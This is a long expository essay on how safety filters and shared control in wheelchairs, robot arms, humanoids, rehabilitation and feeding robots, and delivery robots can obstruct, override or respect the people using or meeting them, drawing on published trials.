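When the chair drives straight at a wall, h falls at the chair's speed. If k is 1 per second, the chair's speed in metres per second may not exceed its distance from the wall in metres minus 0.5. The chair may go 1.0 m/s at a distance of 1.5 m, but only 0.2 m/s at 0.7 m. If the driver asks for 0.8 m/s at 0.7 m, the chair goes 0.2 m/s, but a request for 0.1 m/s or for reverse goes through unchanged. If she starts 1.5 m from the wall and holds the joystick fully forward, the chair is 0.87 m away after one second,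 0.64 m after two and 0.55 m after three, and it never gets closer than 0.5 m.

The constant k sets how early the slowing begins. On a chair with a top speed of 1.0 m/s, slowing starts at 2.5 m if k is 0.5, at 1.5 m if k is 1 and at 1.0 m if k is 2. The chair stops at the same place whatever the value of k, so a technician who raises k makes the chair feel less restrictive without bringing it closer to anything. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar parameter that turns a permissive filter into one that intervenes early.

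The claim that a safety filter will "never" let a robot hit an obstacle assumes accurate sensors, instant brakes and obstacles that stay where they are. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) put a barrier filter on a simulated robot arm that had to reach through the openings of a shelf. The arm still averaged 16.8 collisions per run, compared with 44.1 when the software ignored obstacles. The software recalculated the motion in small steps and used approximations, so the arm could briefly cross the safety boundary between steps.

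### Tables and doorways

Suppose the woman in the wheelchair wants to eat at a table. The front of her chair has to go under the tabletop, but the filter treats the table as an obstacle and stops her half a metre short, so she can't reach her plate. Pushing the joystick harder doesn't move the chair any closer. She has decided where to go and steered accurately, and the filter is working as designed.

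Side margins can keep a wheelchair from getting through a doorway in the same way. A chair 65 cm wide, perfectly centred in an 80 cm doorway, has 7.5 cm to spare on each side. A 10 cm side margin would require an 85 cm opening, so the user could not get through however well she drove. The chair in *SWADAPT1*, a trial of a driving-assistance module, is 62 cm wide and would also be too wide, with 9 cm on each side. With a 5 cm margin, the wider chair could get through if the user stayed within 2.5 cm of the centre line.

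A designer cannot just remove the margin, because it absorbs errors in sensing and braking. How, Wang and Mihailidis (2013), in *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments*, measured how consistently a chair stopped in front of various obstacles. With their earlier system, the standard deviation of the stopping distance ranged from 7.8 to 10.8 cm across obstacles. A better camera and faster software reduced it to between 1.6 and 3.7 cm. A cautious margin of three standard deviations would therefore have shrunk from 23–32 cm to 5–11 cm. The chair was moving straight ahead at only 0.16 m/s, so these measurements are only a rough guide to side clearance, but they suggest that better sensors could let a chair through some narrower doorways without making it less safe.

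Another solution is to exempt some obstacles. LUCI, a commercial collision-avoidance system for powered wheelchairs, ignores obstacles above the chair's power base so that the chair can pull up to tables and desks, according to its makers' white paper in Mobility Management (2021). As a result, it won't stop the chair for a tabletop that is too low for the driver's knees.

LUCI also stops drivers who need the chair to touch something. The white paper in Mobility Management mentions drivers who push things open with the footplate, pull up against the dashboard of a van or jam the chair against a surface to transfer safely. For these cases, a button above the joystick disengages the system for 20 seconds, including its protection against drop-offs. Even at 0.3 m/s, a chair can travel six metres in that time. The makers also recommend the button for false alarms, which they put at about 4 per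 cent. They tell drivers in Mobility Management that "If you disagree with LUCI you win", but this is true only of drivers who can reach and press the button.

The software could also reduce the margin when the driver is heading for a table and keep it when she is heading for a wall. But it would then need information about her destination, and the filter would lose its main advantage over software that infers goals.

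### Two trials in long-term care

How and colleagues developed their system for older people with cognitive impairments, whom many institutions bar from powered wheelchairs for fear of collisions. The software uses a camera on the front of the chair to detect nearby objects, and blocks movement to the forward left, straight ahead or forward right, depending on where an object is. If the chair stays stopped for about two seconds, a voice suggests a way out, such as "try turning left", and repeats the advice every five seconds.

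In tests without patients, the researchers drove the chair at a wall, a walking frame, a cane, a standing person and a person stepping into its path, 20 times each. It stopped all 100 times and raised no false alarm in 20 runs with nothing in the way.

The trial with residents of a care institution was much less conclusive. Five people enrolled and two finished, a 69-year-old with mild impairment and a 62-year-old with moderate impairment. Each drove a course with foam walls five times without the system and then five times with it. With the system, the 69-year-old's share of right turns completed without a collision rose from 10 to 100 per cent, but the share for left turns fell from 80 to 70 per cent. The 62-year-old's share for straight sections rose from 70 to 100 per cent. Both had fewer frontal collisions and found driving less demanding with the system, but neither finished the course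 faster, and the 62-year-old took longer.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers randomised the order of the two conditions, but only people assigned to use the system second completed the study. Some collisions still occurred because the camera could not see to the sides, behind, or within about half a metre of itself. How and colleagues did not test doorways, tables or transfers to a bed, which they listed as work for later versions.

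Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment*, did include a table. They worked with ten residents of three care homes in British Columbia, aged 62 to 98, all with mild-to-moderate cognitive impairment. A researcher simulated the software with a wireless joystick. The residents knew this, but several of their remarks suggested they thought the chair was acting on its own.

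The chair had three modes. In the first, it slowed down within 60 cm of an obstacle and stopped at 30 cm, although drivers could continue at a very slow "docking" speed when the task was to park close to something. In the second, it steered away from obstacles at 30 cm, and slowed or stopped only when there was no free space ahead or the driver was parking. In the third, it drove itself, and the resident could only tell it to stop. Each resident tried every mode three times on each of five tasks, for 45 runs in all, and ranked the modes after each task.

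The residents preferred steering correction to stopping in 28 of 50 comparisons and stopping in 9:

| Task | Preferred steering correction | Preferred stopping | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a lift | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Pulling up to a table | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Backing into a parking space | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Driving along a hallway | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Obstacle course | 7 | 3 | 0 |

They also preferred steering correction to automatic driving, by 26 to 17. Both overall differences were statistically significant, but with only ten people, the differences within individual tasks were not. The human operator probably steered better than real software would have, so the results show how residents judged assistance that was done well. The study did not include a mode without assistance because the researchers considered it too dangerous for several participants.

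### Stopping, steering and warning

The care-home residents mostly minded being obstructed, when the chair stopped, more than being overridden, when it steered them elsewhere. Their complaints help to explain why. One man said the stopping mode "stopped a lot" and left him to find a way round by trial and error. A woman complained that "it takes hours to get in here". Steering correction changed their direction but kept them moving towards where they wanted to go.

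How and colleagues summarise an earlier trial that supports the same conclusion. Eighteen adults with physical or cognitive disabilities, most of them older, drove a chair called CARMEN around a household course. Some could not finish when the chair only prevented collisions, but all finished when it shared the steering. However, drivers with high cognitive ability may have resisted the help.

Steering correction also caused frustration. The man who found the stopping mode unhelpful was annoyed when the chair corrected him as he backed into a parking space, because he thought he could manage alone. Two residents noticed jerky movements when their direction differed widely from the operator's. Viswanathan and colleagues also point out that steering correction may deprive drivers of the chance to practise. It also requires more of the software, which has to detect both obstacles and where there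 is room to move.

Stopping requires only a distance measurement, which may be why it remains common as a last resort. *Voice-controlled autonomous navigation for smart wheelchairs using ROS-based SLAM* describes a chair that plans its own route around obstacles but slows and, if necessary, stops when something comes too close. This is partly a safeguard against speech recognition errors. When such an error occurs, stopping may protect the driver's decision, since the chair would otherwise carry out a command the driver never gave.

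A warning doesn't obstruct or override the driver's command, but it works only if the driver notices it, understands it and reacts in time. At 0.3 m/s, a driver 60 cm from an obstacle has two seconds to do this. In How and colleagues' trial, where the chair had already stopped and there was no hurry, one participant followed 76.5 per cent of the correct voice prompts and the other followed 56.4 per cent. People may also have good reasons to ignore a prompt. One of Viswanathan and colleagues' participants objected to directions that conflicted with where he meant to go, and another was tired of the voice.

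Warnings can also come through the hands. Several of the care-home residents understood the vibration of the joystick as a sign to be careful. *A prototype power assist wheelchair that provides for obstacle detection and avoidance* (Simpson, LoPresti and colleagues, 2005) describes a hand-propelled chair with motorised wheels for people with visual impairments. As the chair nears an obstacle, the wheels become harder to turn, so the driver feels the obstacle before reaching it. Light resistance only warns her, but resistance too strong for her arms to overcome has the same effect as a brake.

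### Changing the command as little as possible

Many designers of safety filters try to change the person's command no more than safety requires, an aim called minimal intervention. They therefore have to define how much two commands differ. In the usual formula, which appears in *Risk-Aware Safety Filters with Poisson Safety Functions and Laplace Guidance Fields* (2025), the filter chooses the safe command with the smallest squared difference from the original.

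Suppose the woman is driving at 0.8 m/s and a table leg is 0.7 m ahead. The filter could slow her to 0.2 m/s, a change of 0.6, or keep her speed and turn the chair at 0.5 radians per second. The squares of these changes are 0.36 and 0.25, so the filter turns the chair. If the designer gives turning twice the weight, its value rises to 0.50 and the filter slows the chair instead. A weight the driver doesn't see can therefore determine whether the chair obstructs her or overrides her.

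A small change to the command can also matter a lot to the person. In the last few centimetres before the filter's boundary, she may be asking for only 0.1 m/s. Reducing that to zero is a tiny intervention under the formula, but it leaves her unable to eat at the table.

The largest test of whether minimal intervention preserves people's sense of agency comes from car racing. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared two filters in a realistic driving simulator. One left the driver alone until the last moment when it could still prevent an accident, then took over completely. The other intervened earlier and more gently, choosing an action close to the driver's own. Under the first filter, a wheelchair that can brake at 1 m/s² could drive at 1.0 m/s until it was a metre from the wall, then brake hard to stop half a metre away. The barrier filter with k = 1 would begin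 to slow it at 1.5 m.

The researchers divided 83 people into three groups with similar driving experience. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with one of the two filters or with none, and then for another five without help. During the ten-minute session, participants knew only that they might receive help.

The gentle filter intervened during 30.3 per cent of the session, compared with 19.7 per cent for the last-moment filter, but its average change to the driver's input was smaller, at 0.184 against 0.305 on the study's scale. Drivers with the gentle filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-moment filter, left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers, and were more satisfied than either of the other groups. The size and abruptness of interventions seem to matter more than their frequency, at least in a racing car.

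Oh and colleagues' conclusion that their filter does not compromise agency compared with having no filter is slightly too strong. Unassisted drivers reported the most control on average, and although the difference from the gentle filter was not statistically significant, that does not show there was no difference. The filter was also not quite minimal. Its learned estimate of safety was too unreliable for a search of all possible actions, so the software considered only mixtures of the driver's action and its own emergency manoeuvre.

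For wheelchairs, the more important limitation is that the racing drivers in the study wanted to avoid the same failure the filter was designed to prevent, which was leaving the track. The woman at the table wants to make the movement that the filter blocks, and a smoother stop would still leave her half a metre away. The study provides good evidence about how a filter should intervene but little about where its boundary should lie.

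People also differ in whether they want such help. Guler and colleagues had ten people operate a simulated arm in virtual reality, with and without blended assistance and with different ways of avoiding obstacles. In the participants' rankings, one group favoured steering without assistance or obstacle avoidance, and another favoured assistance combined with the barrier filter. Blended assistance without the filter tended to cause more collisions than unassisted steering, which is consistent with Trautman's objection to averaging. With so few participants, none of the differences in the combined ratings were statistically significant.

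*Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) reports that nine of ten people operating a legged robot preferred assistance for prolonged operation, although the assistance did not make the robot significantly safer. The robot's share of control fell from 0.3 to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick, so people could take over by steering. A wheelchair could use the same rule, which is the reverse of the one used in the robot arms that take more control as their confidence rises.

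*CoNav Chair* (2025) found that people's share of control was nearly four times lower when the wheelchair shared the driving than when they drove manually, and interpreted this as a sign that shared control was less of a burden. That is plausible for a long corridor, but the figure would be the same if a driver had stopped steering because her commands had no effect.

### Drivers who could not go without a filter

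The comparison so far has mostly been with driving freely, which many people cannot do. Seven of the ten residents in Viswanathan and colleagues' study used manual chairs, and five of those seven had already failed to get a powered one because they could not drive safely. One of them thought the system made her a better driver. *AVD* (2026) notes that the standard joystick also excludes people with quadriplegia, severe tremors or profound visual impairment, and that commercial devices still largely fail to meet their needs. Someone who must otherwise wait for a nurse to push her gains a great deal from a chair that takes her down the corridor, even if it stops half a metre short of the table.

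The clearest support for this defence comes from a powered wheelchair that Viswanathan and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work. The driver chose a path on a screen, and the chair gently pulled her back whenever she strayed from it. Five people aged 16 to 48 with cerebral palsy or brain injuries tried it. All of them could drive it independently, which none had been able to do with a powered chair before.

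The evidence for older people is weaker. In a trial summarised by How and colleagues, six nursing-home residents with mild dementia tried a chair that stopped when a padded skirt touched something. After twelve hours of training, one resident moved around more and felt better as a result, while another disliked the chair's slowness and bulk. The other four were not suitable for extended use. A filter may therefore be necessary for some people to drive, but not sufficient.

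The defence is also stronger in a crowded corridor than at an empty table. In the corridor, the filter protects people who never agreed to the risk, and one resident valued it because "it protects people from me in the chair". At the table, it mainly protects the driver's own knees and the furniture. Stopping her there without her agreement is paternalistic and benefits her little. It would be reasonable to accept a wide margin in the corridor and still insist on a way to reach the table.

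The need for a filter also does not justify any particular setting. A skilled driver who finds the safety margin too wide can go back to an ordinary wheelchair. The most experienced driver in Viswanathan and colleagues' study said that the system made no difference to his driving and that he would not use it. Someone who is allowed to drive only with the filter does not have that option, so a badly chosen margin restricts her far more.

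The right setting may also change from day to day. Both participants in How and colleagues' study had one day with many more collisions than usual, so the researchers recommend offering several levels of assistance. Too much help may also erode skill. One care-home resident feared that she would "forget how to drive" if the chair always drove itself. In the racing study, drivers who had practised with either filter were slightly slower afterwards than those who had practised without one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

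How and colleagues also describe a smart wheelchair for children with disabilities. Trainers reduced the wheelchair's assistance as the children improved. In one study, three of the four children had learned to use at least three driving skills independently after eight weeks. For someone with dementia, the assistance may instead have to increase over the years, and someone else may decide when.

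## When a robot resists being pushed, held or guided by hand

A person within reach of a robot arm can correct its movement by pushing it. If the arm is carrying her coffee too high above the table, for example, she can push it down. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues use this example in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) to show a flaw in the usual way of making robots safe to touch: the correction lasts only while she keeps pushing.

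### Why the arm goes back

The arm's software plans a path in advance, with a position for each moment. Many times a second, it compares the arm's actual position with the planned one, and the motors work to reduce the difference. The calculation doesn't include the cause of the difference, so the software corrects for a push from a human hand in the same way as for a heavy cup or a worn joint.

The most common method for arms that people may touch is impedance control, which Neville Hogan set out in 1985. It makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned position:

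force = stiffness × displacement + damping × difference from the planned speed

If the woman moves along with the arm at its planned speed, only the spring resists her. At a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, holding the arm 10 cm below its path takes 300 × 0.1 = 30 N, about the force needed to hold up a three-kilogram bag. When she lets go, the spring pulls the arm back up, moving the cup away from where she chose to put it.

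Holding the arm still is harder, because the planned position keeps moving. If it advances at 10 cm per second, the gap after two seconds is 20 cm and the spring pulls with 60 N.

A softer spring would help her but make the arm less accurate. At 30 N/m, she could hold the arm 10 cm off its path with only 3 N. But unless the software allowed for the weight, a full 400 g mug, which weighs about 4 N, would make the arm sag by 13 cm, compared with 1.3 cm at the higher stiffness. Stiffness therefore determines both how precisely the arm carries things and how strong a person must be to move it. Engineers call the opposite property compliance, which is how far the arm gives way under a given force.

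Even a very compliant arm returns to its path after being pushed. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) describe other standard responses, such as stopping on contact or going limp so that the person can guide the arm freely. After these responses, too, the robot resumes its earlier plan. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) similarly criticises shared control because people can correct the robot's motion in the moment but cannot change its later behaviour.

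### Reading a push as a correction

Bajcsy and colleagues observe that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence about what the person wants. Their method still pulls the robot towards its plan like a spring, but it uses the push to change that plan.

The software scores each possible path on a few features, such as how close the cup stays to the table and how upright it is. Each feature has a weight, and the plan is the path with the best weighted total. When the sensors register a push, the software bends the planned path in the direction of the push. The bend spreads smoothly to the neighbouring points, while the start and end stay fixed. The software takes the bent path as its estimate of what the person wants and adjusts each weight:

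new weight = old weight + learning rate × (feature total on the bent path − feature total on the planned path)

Suppose the path has ten points, each scored from 0 to 1 for closeness to the table. The planned path totals 2, the path bent by the push totals 3, and the learning rate is 0.1, so the weight on closeness rises from 0 to 0.1. The software plans again with the new weight, and the arm stays lower for the rest of the task. If a second push raises the total from 2.5 to 3.3, the weight rises to 0.18.

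Simply adopting the bent path would change only the stretch around the push. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a robot that learned weights kept a cup clear of a laptop after four corrections, while one that only bent its path needed more. Learned weights also apply to the rest of the task, so a robot pushed closer to one table will stay closer to the next.

Ten people tested the method on a Kinova arm that carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high in another, and passed over a laptop in a third. Each participant did every task twice with the learning method and twice with ordinary impedance control. With the learning method, they used significantly less force, spent less time pushing and got closer to the desired result. On seven-point scales where higher was better, their average rating for how well the robot understood them was 5.1 with the learning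 method and 1.7 with impedance control. Their ratings for how little effort it took were 5.1 and 1.25.

The set-up made it easier for the robot to learn from pushes. The experimenters chose the correct path, showed it to the participants and gave the software the one feature that needed correcting, so there was little else a push could be meant to correct. All ten participants also had technical backgrounds.

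Participants did not find the learning arm any more predictable. One thought that a hard enough push made it "fall into another mode". Losey and colleagues kept some resistance in the arm partly because a person who feels none can't tell what the robot is planning or whether it needs another correction. A person who feels the resistance fade knows that the plan has changed.

The method works less well for people with weak arms. The bend is proportional to the force, so when someone can push only a third as hard, the bend is a third as large and the robot learns roughly a third as much. A designer can raise the learning rate to compensate, but then accidental knocks will also have a larger effect.

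### Pushes that the software misreads

It is hard to push a seven-jointed arm down without also twisting it. Suppose the push that brought the cup closer to the table also tilted it, and the total for uprightness fell from 9 to 8.4. The rule would then lower the weight on uprightness by 0.06, and the robot would do less to keep the coffee in the cup. She would have to correct the robot again to undo a change she didn't intend.

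Losey and colleagues' remedy is to change only the weight of the feature that the push altered most. Here the push altered closeness most, by 1, so the weight on uprightness stays the same. But if the tilt had reduced uprightness by 1.2 points, the software would have changed the weight on uprightness and left the weight on closeness unchanged.

In their second experiment, 12 people compared this rule with the original one. This rule produced fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo things. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the robot ended up with more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, the rule helped preserve the correct angle, but the robot learned the height less accurately. The rule made no significant difference to how long or how hard people pushed.

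A worse problem arises when the person cares about something that the software does not represent. If the software represents only height and she twists the gripper to straighten the cup, it will treat any slight change in height as something she wanted. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) showed that a robot arm with this kind of limitation learned a false preference about height and moved erratically.

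Their software first checks whether it can explain the push. It calculates the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount and compares it with the actual one:

confidence = constant / (actual effort² − least effort²)

If a person pushes the robot with an effort of 10 when 9.5 would have been enough, the difference between the squares of the two efforts is about 10. If she twists it with an effort of 10 when the change in height needed only 2, the difference is 96, and the software's confidence is about a tenth as high. The software learns less from a push when its confidence is lower.

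Twelve people tried the check on tasks where the software either did or did not represent the feature they had to correct. When the software did not represent the feature, the check brought the robot significantly closer to the desired behaviour, and participants noticed less false learning. When the software did represent it, the check made no significant difference. Participants did not think that the robot with the check understood them better or completed the task better overall. The check prevents false learning but cannot teach the robot what the woman wants, so she still has to hold the cup straight herself.

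The check can also fail. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm away from their bodies, some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop. The software represented the laptop but not the body, so it inferred with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop. An accidental knock can also pass, because the check measures whether a push fits a known feature, not whether it was intentional. For example, an elbow that hits the arm squarely from above looks like an efficient correction of the arm's height.

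The timing of a person's correction may supply some of the missing evidence. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people to train software on both the timing and the content of corrections. One version assumes that the person sees the robot's behaviour get steadily worse until she intervenes, and another assumes that she sees it improve first and then get worse. The content of the corrections was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, and their timing was particularly useful for predicting when she would intervene. Software that combined them did well at both, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

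In this arrangement the person pauses the robot before correcting it, so she doesn't have to push against the spring. But the software could get the timing wrong for people who move slowly. If someone needs three seconds to reach the pause button, the software will treat those three seconds as time when she was content with the robot.

### Humanoids that give way

A two-legged robot can fall when someone pushes it, which gives its designers a reason to treat pushes as disturbances. *CEER2* (2026) does this deliberately in its lowest control layer. The training program pushes the robot's upper body while leaving the desired motion unchanged, so the robot learns to follow that motion stiffly. A higher layer then adds compliance.

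*CompliantBot* (Li, Zhu et al., 2026) measured the effect of such training on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The researchers pulled it with 5 or 10 N at seven places on its body while it copied recorded movements. A robot trained without pulls gave way by 10.0 cm on average, while one trained with pulls but still rewarded for accuracy gave way by only 6.8 cm. Exposure to human contact in training can therefore make a robot harder to move if the designers leave its rewards unchanged.

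Their own method replaces the reward for accuracy with a reward for reducing the force during a pull. The resulting robot gave way by 18.8 cm and completed 99.8 per cent of trials, compared with 97.5 per cent for the robot trained without pulls.

Two other projects found that giving way can help a humanoid stay stable, so safety is a weaker reason for stiffness than it may seem. In *CompliantWBC* (2026), a stiff controller resisted a push at the pelvis and failed, while a compliant one put less strain on the leg joints and kept the robot upright. *Compliant GMT* (2026) reports that a compliant robot coped better with disturbances and performed almost as well without them.

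However, Li and colleagues restore the reward for accuracy as soon as the pull ends, and they count a quick return to the original motion as a success. That is right if someone has only steadied the robot as it passed. But if a person has moved the robot's hand away from her face, the robot will yield while she holds it and bring the hand back when she lets go.

### When the gripper should let go

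A robot that hands someone a mug needs a rule for when to open its gripper. One rule is to open once the load on the gripper drops below a threshold as the person takes the mug's weight. If the mug weighs 4 N and the threshold is 1 N, the person must support more than 3 N before the robot lets go. Another rule is to open when the person pulls hard enough.

Suppose a robot hands a woman a mug of hot tea and lets go only when she pulls with at least 5 N. If she can manage only 3 N, she cannot take the mug, and the robot obstructs her at the last step of a task it has otherwise done well. If the designer lowers the threshold to 1 N, the arm's own movement can trigger the release, which could spill the tea in her lap. A 400 g mug exerts that much force when the arm brakes at 2.5 m/s².

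A designer can program a robot to release a mug at a light pull only after its arm has stopped and a camera shows the person's fingers around the handle. These checks make a spill less likely, although the camera cannot tell whether the person's grip will hold. A spoken "let go" command would give the person an override that does not depend on strength. A designer who tests the robot only on people with strong hands may require a pull that prevents spills but leaves others tugging at the mug.

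### Help that replaces the patient's effort

Rehabilitation robots apply the same spring-like force to a person's body. In *Relational Autonomy with Robots*, Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) describe them as giving hands-on assistance, typically by sensing and applying force to affected limbs. Here the planned path is an exercise, such as reaching forward, and the robot pulls the patient's arm towards that path.

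With a stiff spring, the robot imposes the movement. At 2,000 N/m, a patient who pulls sideways with 10 N moves her arm only 5 mm off the path. Someone who cannot move the arm at all may need this. The usual objection is that people save effort when they can. Because the robot completes the exercise whether or not the patient tries, she may gradually contribute less, which rehabilitation engineers call slacking. She then gets less practice at producing the movement herself, and that practice is the purpose of the exercise.

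An assist-as-needed controller tries to prevent this by withdrawing help when the patient does well. A simple version recalculates the assistance after each repetition:

next assistance = 0.9 × current assistance + 1 N for each centimetre of error

If the robot supplies 20 N and the patient misses the path by 2 cm, the next assistance is 0.9 × 20 + 2 = 20 N, so the force stays the same. If she works harder and halves her error, it falls to 19 N, then 18.1 N, and eventually approaches 10 N. If she relaxes, her error grows and the assistance rises again. Without the factor of 0.9, the assistance would rise until the error disappeared and then stay at that level, however little effort she made.

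The path of the patient's arm alone cannot show whether this works, because a robot can move a passive arm along a perfect path. A therapist would have to measure the patient's own force or muscle activity, and would still need to check whether the extra effort leads to better movement at home.

Assist-as-needed control also lets whoever set the exercise choose the movement. A patient who decides halfway to reach for something else will still feel a pull towards the original target. In therapy she may well have agreed to this, and to having help withdrawn so that she works harder. The same policy would be paternalistic in a robot arm in her kitchen if she had asked only for her coffee.

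### Eating with a robot in a palliative hospital

Many people who need a robot arm cannot push one. Vallès-Peris and colleagues observed nine such patients, aged 52 to 86, in a Barcelona hospital for geriatric and palliative care. All had severe difficulty moving their upper bodies, and each ate five snacks with a feeding robot called Nyam. Three patients controlled it with a button, three controlled it by looking at it and opening their mouths, and three used a version that also spoke.

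Nyam holds its spoon with a magnet that releases it in a collision, and its software stops the arm if the force on the joints exceeds a limit. These measures protect the patient, but they don't let her redirect the spoon.

The engineer did guide the arm by hand. One day a patient, called Miguel in the study, was too unwell to sit in his chair, so the engineer had to set the robot up again for the bed. He led the arm through the scooping movement and up to Miguel's mouth, where it had to stop one or two centimetres away because Miguel could barely move his head. This kind of setup usually took about 20 minutes, but sometimes 45.

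The patients could not choose their snack. Miguel asked for custard and got fat-free yogurt, because the arm tipped its spoon after scooping and thinner desserts ran off. Eating half to three quarters of a yogurt took at least ten minutes, and the spoon could not pick up the rest. The designers had given the three versions different levels of autonomy, but the observers noticed no real difference between them.

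Even so, the patients said the robot was good for their autonomy and well-being. A 52-year-old man had learned to open his mouth as the spoon arrived and described the experience as "a bit like being part of the robot yourself". Mechanically, he was the compliant partner, because he adjusted to a path that the robot repeated.

Vallès-Peris and colleagues use relational autonomy, the view that people are autonomous through their relationships with others, to explain the good ratings. Patients with little movement already depend on nurses, relatives and equipment, and the robot brought more people to the bedside, including visiting grandchildren and staff who came in to watch. An 86-year-old woman wanted to continue, and when the interviewer asked whether she meant with the robot or with the visitors, she answered, "With all these people." She also said that eating on their own was better than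 anything else for patients who could do it.

This explanation is plausible and agrees with van Loon and colleagues' finding that nursing-home residents keep their autonomy when others respond to them. But it makes the ratings weak evidence that the robot helped patients carry out their decisions. Vallès-Peris and colleagues acknowledge that taking part in a study can itself make people more positive, and two of the three researchers belong to the team that designed the robot. An engineer, a nurse and a care assistant also attended every meal. If a hospital bought the robot to save staff time, its patients would have less of the company that patients in the study enjoyed.

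## When a robot's own task takes up the path or the conversation

Unlike a feeding robot, which works for the patient in front of it, a delivery robot on a pavement works for a restaurant and a customer several streets away. A woman in a wheelchair who meets it has given it no command and cannot control it. She only wants to get past it, but it can stop her from going where she has decided to go by standing in her way.

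### Why a robot freezes in a crowd

A mobile robot detects people with a laser scanner or camera and predicts where each will be over the next few seconds. It then looks for a path to its destination that avoids all those positions, and repeats the calculation several times a second.

Predictions of where a person will walk become less certain the further ahead they reach. Suppose a man 50 cm wide is walking towards the robot down the middle of a pavement 3 m wide. He may drift to either side, so the software reserves an extra 30 cm on each side of him for every second of prediction. If he and the robot will meet in one second, that leaves 95 cm free on each side, and a robot 60 cm wide can get through. If they will meet in three seconds, it leaves only 35 cm, which is too narrow, so the robot stops, even though the man would leave 1.25 m on each side if he kept walking straight.

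With one pedestrian, the problem soon disappears, because the robot's prediction improves as the pedestrian approaches and a gap opens. On a busy pavement, somebody is always three seconds away, and the robot may stand still until the crowd thins. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in 2010. They argued that better predictions of each person would not solve it, because a dense crowd may have no gap even if the robot knows exactly where everyone is going. People get through crowds because others make room for them, so the robot's planner has to account for people making room for the robot too.

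In the reciprocal velocity obstacle method, which Thomas (2019) discusses in *Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments*, a doctoral thesis at Simon Fraser University, each party assumes that the other will do part of the avoiding. If a robot and a pedestrian need to shift 60 cm in total to miss each other, the robot moves 30 cm and expects the pedestrian to do the same. But a blind pedestrian may not know the robot is there, and a wheelchair user can't step sideways. If the pedestrian doesn't move, the robot is 30 cm short and has to stop directly in front of someone who will find it hard to get round it.

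### Who goes first at a doorway

A robot that relies on people to make room needs a way to decide who goes first. Thomas studied this at a doorway, where only one party can pass at a time. He divided a laboratory with a wall and had a person and a wheeled robot swap sides through the opening, one starting two metres from it and the other four. He gave the right of way to whichever was nearer, because that party would arrive first and two people would normally do the same. Each participant did five trials, going out with the right of way and coming back without it.

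In the first experiment, the robot reacted only once someone was in its path. It backed up 15 cm, waited two seconds if it had the right of way or eight if it did not, and then advanced. If the person came forward while it was waiting, it backed off and turned aside. If the person blocked its advance, it stopped, waited and eventually retreated, so anyone could make it give way by standing still.

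Two robots running this program went in the intended order in all 44 valid trials. The 20 human participants, mostly students, almost always went first when they had the right of way. When the robot had it, they gave way in only about half of the trials in which they were free to choose. Six always gave way and five never did. The other nine switched in the last trial, after the experimenter had explained how the system worked. Four of them began to give way and five stopped, so the explanation had no consistent effect.

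When people respected the robot's right of way, both parties reached their destinations in 14.3 seconds on average, and in 19.6 seconds when they did not. Thomas concludes that a shared space works more efficiently if people give way when it is the robot's turn. That is true if the robot's time counts as much as the person's. Someone who goes out of turn may still arrive sooner by delaying the robot, and Thomas acknowledges that people may not care about the combined time.

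For the second experiment, he programmed the robot to act more confidently. It used each party's distance to the door to decide in advance who should go first. If the person was nearer, it pulled over well before the doorway to leave room. If the robot was nearer, it sped up from 0.5 to 0.8 m/s. It also signalled its intentions with coloured lights and chirps.

Another 20 students took part. They gave way in 65 per cent of the crossings where they were free to choose and the robot had the right of way, compared with 51 per cent in the first experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant. Thomas discarded 11 of the 200 crossings because of errors, up from 5 in the first experiment, and most of these errors happened when the person and the robot both pressed ahead.

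The participants' comments were more divided than before. One called the encounter "better than human" because there was no awkwardness over who should go first. But some of the most negative comments came from people who had sometimes given way and felt the robot had forced them to. Three participants thought a robot should never have the right of way, compared with one in the first experiment. Thomas named this reaction "Agency Alienation". He thought the robot's more social behaviour appealed to people willing to treat it as a social being, but put off those who were not.

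The evidence for this is thin. A rise from one objector in 20 to three could easily be due to chance. Average satisfaction barely changed, which is consistent with polarisation but also with no effect. The second robot also differed from the first in its speed, lights, sounds and planning, so the experiment can't show which of these people disliked. For example, people may dislike a machine accelerating towards a narrow doorway, whatever its social standing.

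The complaint about being forced still matters for anyone who measures success by how often people give way, because someone who steps aside willingly and someone who feels pushed look the same in the robot's log.

Thomas also sets out an objection to his own project. A sceptic could say that a robot has only its owner's aims, so people who give way to it are giving way to a company that wants the public's courtesy but accepts no duties in return. The objection is weaker in a workplace, where the robot and the people around it may serve the same organisation, than on a pavement, where most passers-by gain nothing from the robot's delivery.

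### Asking people to move

A robot that cannot get past someone could also speak. In 2021 Franziska Babel and colleagues published two online experiments on what a robot might say when its task conflicts with someone's plans, one about a cleaning robot in a public place and the other about a robot in the home. They adapted 15 strategies from psychology, from friendly appeals to commands and threats. The friendly and neutral strategies were more acceptable and more effective. Commands and threats frightened some people or provoked reactance, the urge to resist pressure.

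This suggests that a robot can be both polite and effective. However, the participants only said how they would respond, and none of them had to give up a place they wanted. A request also works only if the person can hear it and can move.

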